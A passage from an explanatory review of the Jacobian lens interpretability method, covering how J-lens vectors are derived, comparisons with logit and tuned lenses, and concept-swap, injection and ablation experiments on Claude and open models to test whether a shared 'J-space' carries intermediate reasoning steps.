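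None of these studies tests whether a swap found with one set of experts works with another. A researcher could find a direction that changes Peru to Japan in quiz questions, then apply the same swap to a novel whose tokens mostly use other experts. The router also takes the residual stream as input, so the swap might change which experts run. To separate the two effects, the researcher could repeat the test using the same experts that ran without the swap. If the swap still worked, it would show that the novel's experts can use a representation found with the quiz's experts. A failure would be ambiguous, because experts that normally run on text about Peru may not store the facts about Japan.

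## The Jacobian lens: finding what a model is poised to say

To test whether a model uses the same representation of Peru in a quiz and a novel, a researcher needs a direction for "Peru". A direction derived only from quiz questions may also capture something about quizzes. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoids this by deriving its directions from a broad sample of text. For each token in the vocabulary and each layer, it gives the direction that on average makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues call such representations verbalizable because the model could put them into words.

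### From small changes to a list of words

Adding a tiny vector to the residual stream vector hₗ(i), at position i in layer l, changes the final stream vector z at position i and at later positions, through the layers that follow. For a small enough change the effect is linear, so doubling the change doubles the effect. The Jacobian matrix ∂z(j)/∂hₗ(i) describes the effect at position j. Each entry gives the change in one number of z(j) per unit of change in one number of hₗ(i).

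A Jacobian holds for one pair of positions in one text. Gurnee and colleagues average over many:

Jₗ = average of ∂z(j)/∂hₗ(i) over texts, positions i, and positions j ≥ i.

They used a thousand samples of 128 tokens each, from text like that used in pretraining. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read a stream vector h from that layer, they multiply it by Jₗ, as a substitute for all the remaining layers, and then apply the model's usual last steps:

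lens(h) = softmax(Wᵤ norm(Jₗh)).

Here norm rescales the vector, Wᵤ is the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers sort the vocabulary by these probabilities and usually look at the first few words.

The average matters because the effect in a single text combines the model's general disposition to say a word with how the concept is used in that text. Suppose that slightly strengthening the concept "Peru" raises the score of the word "Peru" by 1 in every text. It also raises one other word by 3, but that word depends on the text, such as "Lima" in a text about capitals or "Spanish" in one about languages. In any one text, "Peru" comes second. Over 20 texts that each use the concept differently, "Peru" still averages 1, while each of the other words averages 3/20 = 0.15.

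However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that a small fraction of position pairs dominates the average in Qwen3-8B. The strongest effects run from a position to itself or its neighbours, or involve a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by many. When the researchers kept only the strongest 20% of pairs, a score for how widely the known intermediate concepts appeared in the readouts rose from 18.7 to 22.1, which suggests that the remaining pairs add mostly noise.

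Fitting the lens requires, for each text, one backward pass through the network per dimension of the stream. This takes a lot of computation but no training or labelled examples. Ten texts were enough for the lens to outperform the two older lenses described below, and Nanda considers that amount of computation feasible even for the largest models. Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants, such as holding attention patterns fixed, and the results changed little. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added meaningless words to the readout.

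### One vector for each token

The rescaling in norm divides every token's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the order of the list. The order depends only on the dot product of h with each token's J-lens vector, which is that token's row of WᵤJₗ once the fixed scaling factors in norm have been folded into Wᵤ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this vector is also the direction in which a small change of a given size raises the token's score most on average. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to look for a concept and to add or remove it.

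The derivation supports the second use better than the first. A Jacobian describes what a small addition to the stream would do, but the readout applies it to the entire stream vector, which isn't small. A word near the top of the list is therefore a good hypothesis about what the model is representing, but an intervention still has to confirm it.

J-lens vectors also overlap. In a stream with only three dimensions, for example, the vector for "Spanish" might be vₛ = (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "French" vₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the stream holds h = (2, 0, 5), which equals 2vₛ + (0, 0, 5), the dot products are 2 for "Spanish" and 1.2 for "French". Both words would score well, but "French" would do so only because its vector overlaps with the one for "Spanish".

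### The J-space

A vocabulary contains many more tokens than the stream has dimensions. The J-lens vectors can therefore span the whole stream, and almost any activation is a sum of them in countless ways. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the sums. Their J-space is the set of all vectors of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0,

where v₁ to vₖ can be any k of the J-lens vectors. They usually set k to 25 or less, because that is about how many vectors they found meaningfully active at once, though they describe the exact choice as somewhat arbitrary.

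Each choice of k J-lens vectors defines a cone that opens out from the origin, and the J-space consists of all these cones together. Despite its name, it is not a linear subspace, which would contain the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each. Suppose the J-lens vectors were the three axes of a three-dimensional stream and k were 2. Then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) would both be in the J-space, but their sum, (1, 2, 1), would not, because it needs three vectors. The negative of the first, (−1, −1, 0), would also be outside the J-space.

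No single projection therefore separates the J-space from the rest of the stream. For each activation, researchers have to find the nearest point in the J-space, which they call the activation's J-space component. The remainder is the non-J-space component. Trying every set of 25 vectors would take far too long, so they use gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time to reduce the remaining error and adjusts the coefficients as it goes. Applied to h = (2, 0, 5), it would select the "Spanish" vector with a coefficient of 2. The remainder, (0, 0, 5), has no component along the "French" vector, so the decomposition omits "French", which the ranked list would have included.

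### Exchanging two concepts

The swap uses the same idea for just two vectors. Let V be the matrix whose columns are vₛ and vₜ. Its pseudoinverse, V⁺, gives the amounts of the two vectors that together best approximate the activation, c = V⁺h. If σ exchanges these two amounts, the new activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

For h = (2, 0, 5), the amounts are c = (2, 0), and exchanging them gives (0, 2). The swap subtracts 2vₛ and adds 2vₜ, so h′ = (1.2, 1.6, 5). This exchanges the dot products with the two vectors and leaves the third number at 5. If the model kept a second copy of "Spanish" in that third number, the swap would not change it, as a test for separate copies requires.

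Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the change. Here the result would be (0.4, 3.2, 5), which contains −2 of "Spanish" and 4 of "French". Doubling can make up for a vector that captures only part of the concept, but it produces an activation further from anything the model would compute by itself, so success at double strength is weaker evidence.

Distributed alignment search looks for the direction that best changes the model's answer, so it can find one that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. J-lens swaps are less prone to this problem because researchers compute each J-lens vector from unrelated text before choosing a task. The vector could still act through such a pathway, but it wasn't selected for doing so. Researchers can also use the same vector in every context without refitting it.

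### Older lenses

The logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate vector, is the J-lens with Jₗ set to the identity matrix. It assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. That is roughly true near the output, where the two lenses agree, but less true in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the logit lens failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM.

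*J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using a Gemma 3 model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, the lower layers shown produce continuations such as "been" and "not", and "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word in the next three layers, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

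The tuned lens also fits a map for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues show this with a question whose answer is "red" and whose intermediate step is Mars. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens's top word is "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. In the early layers, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because it adds a constant that is the same for every text.

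The researchers also collected six sets of prompts with a known but unspoken intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than either of the other lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but its vectors had the largest effects in ablations and swaps. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions also changed some answers, although people use those lenses primarily for decoding, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes.

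### Why a Jacobian finds the intermediate step

Nanda explains the tuned lens's failure by comparing it to a regression. A regression finds what the final layer usually contains when "spider" is present earlier, including everything the later layers compute from "spider". A Jacobian instead measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that further computation.

For example, suppose the strength of "spider" is 2 in texts about spiders and 0 in all others. Later layers pass this strength unchanged to the score of the word "spider". They also raise the score of "eight" steeply from 0 to 4 as the strength passes 1, and otherwise leave it flat. A regression line has a slope of 4/2 = 2 for "eight" and 1 for "spider", so a lens based on regression would rank "eight" first. But at strengths of 0 and 2, a small change in strength has no effect on the score of "eight",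 so the average Jacobian is 0 for "eight" and 1 for "spider". The J-lens would therefore show "spider", the intermediate step.

Yan and colleagues point to a theorem that seems to contradict this explanation. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian equals the regression slope. In the spider example, a bell curve with the same mean and spread would place some texts near a strength of 1, where a small change has a large effect on "eight". The average Jacobian and the regression slope for "eight" would then both be about 1.6, so either lens would rank "eight" above "spider". Nanda's contrast therefore depends on activations not being Gaussian. Superposition makes that likely, since it relies on most features being at zero most of the time. Yan and colleagues treat the gap between the average Jacobian and the regression slope as an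 error in the lens, because they judge the lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction, but the gap may be an advantage for finding intermediate steps.

The theorem also assumes the output depends on only one activation. In a transformer, the output also depends on activations at other positions. If these are correlated with the first activation, a regression on that activation alone will include some of their effects in its estimate. The Jacobian holds the other positions' activations at that layer fixed.

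Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens to its counting effects on later tokens. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Michael Jordan" but may well come a few words later. In Anthropic's tests, variants of the J-lens that count only the effect on the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, although the researchers found them noticeably better in earlier layers when they read the lists themselves.

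### Why concepts line up with words

The circuits that use the concept "basketball" could represent it with any shared direction, even one unrelated to the model's output vocabulary. Nanda suggests that they use the output direction because some of the computations that use a concept lead the model to output the word for it. If representing "basketball" at the word "Jordan" sometimes leads the model to write "basketball", then training repeatedly pushes the shared direction towards the one that produces the word.

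Gurnee and colleagues add that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary needs little translation. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart. Both explanations are informal, and neither implies a perfect match. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into digits, yet a model that has worked out "twenty-two" probably represents it with one direction. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and list others wrongly. Errors in a direction probably matter more when researchers intervene, because ablating an inexact direction removes only part of the concept and may disturb something else.

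### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens can name only concepts that have their own token. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Llama 3.1 8B should infer "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but the J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place. Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" loses their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. When the researchers split ordinary words in two, such as "air" and "port", the average of the two parts' vectors identified the original word among 500 candidates only 23 to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

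Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens, which averages the activations from passages that lead up to a given word or phrase. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, whereas swapping the first fragments of their names failed to do so. But the template lens resembles a regression, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer without the intermediate steps.

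Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens takes the top tokens from the J-lens as possible beginnings of phrases, has the model complete them, and compares each resulting phrase with the activation. Across five models, it placed the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The rate was at least 80% in every model when the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, which is possible only when the concept is already known.

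Sparse autoencoders do not depend on the vocabulary, so they can find features that have no name. Natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, use one model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions can express phrases and relations, but the method requires much more compute. Because the two models learn together, the first may also produce unsupported details that the second has learned to use.

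### Other gaps in the readout

Even with a larger vocabulary, the J-lens would produce a flat list of words. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could come from either "the dog bites the man" or "the man bites the dog". Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that models also organise these concepts in a way the lens does not capture. At some positions, the top words make no sense to human readers. The researchers have not measured how often this happens, and do not know whether such words are noise, traces of concepts without a token, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise.

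In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all readouts are like this. Early layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or one average matrix may be too crude an approximation of so many later layers. Yan and colleagues found that the linear approximation's errors in Qwen3-8B are smaller for layers closer to the output. This gives some support to the second explanation, but we would expect large errors in the early layers whether or not those layers contained anything to read.

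## What one J-space representation can be used for

A word at the top of a J-lens readout may name a concept the model is using, or it may only reflect a decision the network makes elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, compares the second case to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To distinguish the two cases, Gurnee and colleagues changed the contents of the J-space and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. They also tested whether instructions could alter those contents. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

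### Reporting a thought

In the simplest experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the word was prominent in the J-lens readout. When the researchers swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, always choosing a target that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap moved the target into the top five in 88% of trials, which shows that the representation affects the answer rather than merely recording it.

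This result is not very surprising, because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word. The researchers therefore tested whether other parts of the model's representation of a concept would work as well. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, or squared length, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

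| Direction of the swap | Target reaches the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% |

The researchers scaled all these changes to the same size, so the table compares the directions at equal strength. In the original concept vector, however, the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space component.

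Even the 5% might depend on the J-space, since later layers could detect rugby from the remainder and write it into the J-space. The effect disappeared when the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates, but this is weak evidence because they clamped them in every layer. Near the output, the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the direction the unembedding uses to score the word, so clamping it there would stop the model from saying "Rugby" almost regardless of how it had reached that answer. Clamping is more informative when the clamped concept differs from the answer, as in the reasoning experiments below.

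### Injected thoughts

Another experiment tested concepts that the model was not about to say. The prompt told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. The researchers wrote the start of the response, including a claim to have detected a thought, and left the model to name the thought. With no vector added, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which was already prominent in the readout at a comma in the prompt. When the researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the prompt, the model named lightning instead.

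Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected concept in most trials. The injection had a strong effect only where the response called for the name of the thought, so it did not simply push the word into the output everywhere. The J-space component of a concept vector worked almost as well as the J-lens vectors. The rest of the concept vector produced few reports even at several times the strength, so equal scaling probably doesn't explain its weakness in the first experiment.

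This experiment tests only whether a model can name an injected concept, because the response already claimed that there was a thought. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could notice an injected concept. They added concept vectors to the activations for a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. With the strongest injections into the first layer, its accuracy seemed to be 97.3%, adjusted for its usual bias toward answering "no".

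However, the apparent detection was just a general bias towards "yes". The same injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

Hahami and colleagues then used two tasks in which such a bias could not help. The model identified which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy (chance is 10%) and picked the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). It could do this only for injections in the early layers. In the layer just after an injection, every attention head shifted its attention most towards the altered sentence, but the model needed many more layers to turn this into an answer. The researchers conclude that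 the model relies on general-purpose mechanisms rather than a special circuit for introspection.

Locating a disturbance is a more limited kind of introspection than naming a thought, because a model can do it without identifying the disturbance's content. The study did not measure the J-space, so it does not show whether the J-space is involved. Model size may also matter. Hahami and colleagues note that earlier work on frontier models included similar control questions and still found evidence of detection.

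### Holding a concept in mind

Gurnee and colleagues also told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers. The readout also included words that describe the mental task, such as "imagine" and "focused". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of text to copy. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven". The copied sentence showed no sign of either task.

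It is less clear how much of this is deliberate control. The target hardly ever appeared unless the prompt mentioned it, but merely mentioning it had nearly as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. This was true for both the concepts and the arithmetic problems. Telling the model not to think about the target had about the same effect as merely mentioning it, much as people told not to think about a white bear end up thinking about one.

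The best evidence of control comes from prompts that said the target was irrelevant to the task. In every model tested, the target then appeared at a much lower level than when the prompt merely mentioned it, though not at zero. So the contents of the J-space depend on what an instruction means and not only on which words it contains. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda said he was surprised that such instructions worked and had no good explanation of the mechanism.

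Failing to suppress a thought also seems to have a detectable effect. In a test with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, "damn" reached the top five in 82% of trials in which the model was supposed to avoid thinking about the concept, and in none of those in which it was supposed to think about it. Anthropic describes this as if Claude were recognising its own lapse, but the word might be a response to the prohibition rather than to the failure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the two.

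An instruction can also change the J-space while barely changing how the model otherwise represents the text it is reading. In one test, researchers showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. This made "python" much more active in the J-space, but hardly changed the reading of a probe for real Python code whose J-space component had been removed. The researchers found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. Text that really had the property moved the probe readings by three to six standard deviations, while the instruction moved them by about one at most. The model therefore had at least two representations of such a property, and only the one in the J-space changed much in response to the instruction.

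### Unstated steps in reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must infer which animal is meant, then look up how many legs it has. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains "spider", but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" representation with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

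The J-space can also hold a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The readout contained "fight" at the start of this second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The swap therefore did more than make the model more likely to say "light", because it also changed the preceding word to one that fits.

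In another experiment, the prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. By the end of the prompt, the readout contained words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping these representations reversed the choice in both cases. Nanda found this especially convincing and could think of no good alternative explanation. Neither "repeat" nor "switch" is itself an answer, so the model must combine it with the previous choice to get A or B.

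The evidence is weaker for a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). This result fits the earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses shared features for opposites in several languages. But Nanda expects a word and its translation to have similar vectors. If they do, editing the English vectors also edits the Chinese ones directly, so the model may not be translating from an English intermediate.

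In longer calculations, the intermediate results appear in order. To complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 needs 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens readout, 21 first ranked top about 71% of the way through the layers and 42 at about 79%, while 49 did so only in the final layers. The researchers checked this order without the J-lens. They took the average difference between activations for two values of an intermediate result and added it to one layer at a time. Changing 21 affected the answer only around 71% of the way through, and changing 42 did so around 79%, so the sequence is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens.

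In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers tried swaps on the same problem:

| Swap | Calculation if the rest stays the same | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

When 63 was swapped in, the answer depended on which number it replaced, so later steps were computing with the value and not just passing it to the output. The third swap suggests that the model had combined "times" and "2" into a single doubling operation. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

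These are selected examples. In a more systematic test with 50 two-step questions, the researchers swapped the unstated intermediate answer for a random alternative of the same kind. The final answer implied by the alternative became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### Ruling out a hidden answer

A successful swap could have a simpler explanation. The vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also replace a little of "8" with "6", which might change the answer without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. In that case, the swap would work in the same layers as a direct swap of "8" for "6", but more weakly.

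Gurnee and colleagues applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. In trials where the swap succeeded, changing the intermediate took effect earlier than changing the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. We would expect this if the model takes two steps. Changing "spider" to "ant" early alters what the later layers look up. Swapping "8" for "6" that early has less effect because the later layers still look up how many legs a spider has and write "8" again.

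Nanda considered a subtler alternative, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might separately recognise that champagne is French and that the answer should be a capital city, then add the two directions to get "Paris" without ever inferring "France". "France" and "Paris" would share a "Frenchness" direction, so swapping either should be about equally effective at a given depth. The difference in depth between the swaps counts against this explanation too. Nanda replicated the core findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some prompts the two swaps were about equally effective there. Some answers that appear to need two steps may therefore come from this kind of addition.

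Even if the J-space holds the intermediate, the model might also use a representation of it elsewhere. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate without using the J-lens. They averaged activations from prompts that hinted at the same concept in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all concepts. They split each probe as before, but with 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10 to 15% of its variance.

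On 90 two-step prompts, swapping the J-space component produced the new answer in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for ordinary J-lens swaps. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also clamped the J-space coordinates of the intermediate, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later layers converting it into J-space content.

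This clamping result is stronger than the one for reports, because holding an intermediate such as "China" fixed does not by itself prevent the model from answering "Beijing". But the researchers clamped all the words in the probe's J-space component as well as the concept's name. If these words sometimes included the answer or a closely related word, the clamp would have blocked some correct answers directly, and the fall to 6% would overstate the role of the intermediate.

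### One country, several questions

To test whether different computations use the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the J-space representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts that asked for different facts. They made the same swap each time, at every position and across a band of middle layers. The model's answer changed from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language, and from Europe to Asia for the continent. Anthropic reports that the currency also changed to the yuan.

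Dehaene and Naccache think this kind of reuse matches global availability, which in their theory makes selected information accessible to many processes. Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion about the model's organisation, arguing that if the model had separate copies for different questions, at most one answer could have changed.

That does not quite follow. Suppose the model has two "France" directions, one it uses to find capitals and another it uses to find languages, and both also make it more likely to say "France". The J-lens vector for "France" would contain some of each direction, since it combines everything that promotes the word. Swapping it would change both copies at once, like the diagonal swap in the toy model with two copies. Alternatively, the edit might change one copy, which a later layer then uses to update the other.

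The experiment rules out copies that the J-lens vector neither includes nor affects. To rule out the others, researchers would need to look for a direction that changes the answer about the capital without changing the answer about the language. If a thorough search found none, the case for a single shared representation would be much stronger. The result for France is still better evidence of sharing than activation overlap, because a single edit changed several answers.

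### When the same swap fails

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four kinds of question, which gave 12 possible swaps per question and 192 in all. The answer that fitted the new item ranked first in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%, but made the activation less natural.

The average combines very different results for each category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Of the 96 swaps between months or between animals, 34 worked, and those between months worked more often. The clean result for France and China is therefore typical of the country swaps but not of the whole experiment.

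In most of the failures, the model kept its original answer, though the new answer often appeared lower in the ranking. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, which leaves an ordinary swap little to exchange. The researchers measured this presence by averaging the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector over the relevant positions. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest.

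Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why the swap fails with number words. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, as it does with the information it uses to continue a Spanish passage. Or it may have a widely shared representation of each number that does not line up with the J-lens vector for the number's name, in which case the swap fails because of a fault in the lens rather than because of how the model works.

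There is some evidence for each. The lens certainly misses some concepts the model uses. On a set of 112 swaps, its success rate fell sharply for concepts whose names have several tokens, while the template lens kept a roughly constant rate, so the model could evidently use those concepts when the researchers had a better direction for them. The number words in the reuse experiment might have the same problem even if each is a single token. The lens may also fail in some models, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful test on a much smaller and older model.

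But swaps of the computed values 21 and 42 worked in the arithmetic problem, so the J-lens does not miss numbers in general. Swaps of 4 and 17, which were given in the prompt, did not work. This suggests that the model puts some results into the J-space but processes the numbers in the prompt elsewhere. The number words in the reuse experiment also came from the prompt, but so did the countries, and swapping the countries worked. The difference between given and computed values therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

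Under either explanation, the model could still have a representation of "seven" outside the J-space that all four questions share. Researchers could test this by using distributed alignment search to find a direction that changes the answer to one question about numbers, then trying the same direction on the other three. If it changed those answers too, the numbers would have a common representation that the J-lens misses. If each question needed its own direction, and changing one didn't affect the other answers, the model's handling of numbers would be fragmented, even though its handling of countries seems largely integrated.

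## Computations that bypass the J-space

A failed swap, like those with number words, may only mean that the J-lens vector is a poor match for the concept. A better test is to apply the same swap in several tasks that depend on the same fact. If some of the answers change, the vector evidently works, and in the tasks where the answer stays the same, the model probably gets the fact from somewhere else.

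### Naming a language and writing in it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such a test with eight short passages, each in a language that the passage never names. With a Spanish passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave these answers before and after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
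|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains one French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap on essentially every trial, while results on the last two tasks hardly changed.

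The J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all of these tasks. The swap is evidence that "Spanish" in the readout did not cause the model to write Spanish, though someone who watched only the readout might have assumed it did because the two occurred together.

It is less certain what the continuation depends on instead. The researchers made the swap at the question's tokens, so the passage may have kept its original J-space contents, and attention heads could have fetched "Spanish" from there. The model may also continue in Spanish because the preceding words are Spanish. Noticing the French sentence requires even less, since the model only has to register that two sentences differ and could do so without identifying either language.

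### Counting characters

A second experiment closes the first of these gaps. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, and earlier research had found features for this count. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven such passages with three tasks: continue the text, say how long a line is, or give the first letter of that number's name.

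The model continued one passage and broke the line at about the right place, while the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F, for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never output one. Swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed 46 to 65 (an exact exchange would give 66) and F to S, but did not move the line break.

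That last result adds little by itself, because swapping two concepts that are both absent changes almost nothing. The stronger evidence is that the model wraps its lines correctly even when the J-lens shows no count at any position, although the lens can read the count when a question calls for it. Here the attention heads had no J-space copy of the count to fetch from an earlier position, or at least none that the lens could detect.

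Grammar and style show a similar pattern. When a passage required an adjective next, the model supplied "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the readout. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The researchers give similar examples for verb tense, British spelling, formality and tone. In each case, the model's next word fitted the property whether or not the property's name was in the J-space.

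### Removing the ten strongest directions

Each of these experiments concerns one piece of information. To find out how much of the model's work depends on the J-space in general, the researchers ablated its contents. At every token position in each of a band of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left in place any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, since removing it might stop the model from saying an answer it had already worked out. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

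Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, it changed the model's predictions much less at most positions. This smaller effect is limited evidence that computations bypass the J-space, because grammar and nearby words are enough to predict many tokens, and a model could lose much of its ability and still get them right. In the published examples of predictions that did change, the model had to infer something about the text as a whole, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species' name. The ablated model's continuations were still fluent but more generic.

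The researchers also tested fourteen tasks. Twelve of them fell into two groups:

| Almost unaffected, even by heavy ablation | Well below the normal score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a given passage (SQuAD) | Trivia questions without options (TriviaQA) |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) | Completing analogies |
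| Classifying sentiment | Decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet |
| Picking the odd one out | Translating |
| | Summarising |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The ablation reduced the model's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to where the model keeps its intermediate results. To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, it has to hold 21 and then 42 in its activations. If it writes "21" first, the next step can read that number from the text. Some of the protection may come from the design of the ablation, though. When the model is about to write "21", that token is among the most likely next tokens, so the ablation leaves its vector in place. In a direct answer, 21 is unlikely to be among them, so the ablation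 can remove it.

The two groups in the table also differ in the form of the answer. The tasks on the left mostly let the model choose from a few options or copy from a text, while most of those on the right require it to produce something new. A damaged representation might still let the model rank four options but not generate the answer unaided. Testing the model on the same trivia questions with and without options would help distinguish this explanation from one based on the kind of reasoning involved.

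Survival is also the harder result to interpret, because a task that survives an ablation may still use the J-space if other directions carry the same content or later layers restore it. In an outside test, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the same kinds of experiment to Qwen3.6-27B and to two looped models, which run the same layers several times. Both looped models also used the J-space selectively. But in one experiment, removing a single direction seemed to have no effect, and an effect appeared only when ten were removed. In the looped model Ouro-2.6B, each pass through the layers tended to rebuild the original content, so an ablation had to cover every remaining pass.

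### Avoiding the obvious answer

Psychologists have a test for separating deliberate from automatic responses. When they flash a word too briefly for people to notice, people become more likely to say that word, even if they are told to say something else. Reliably avoiding the word seems to require awareness of it. Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test for Sonnet 4.5. One prompt mentioned a trip with "croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower". The model then had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one.

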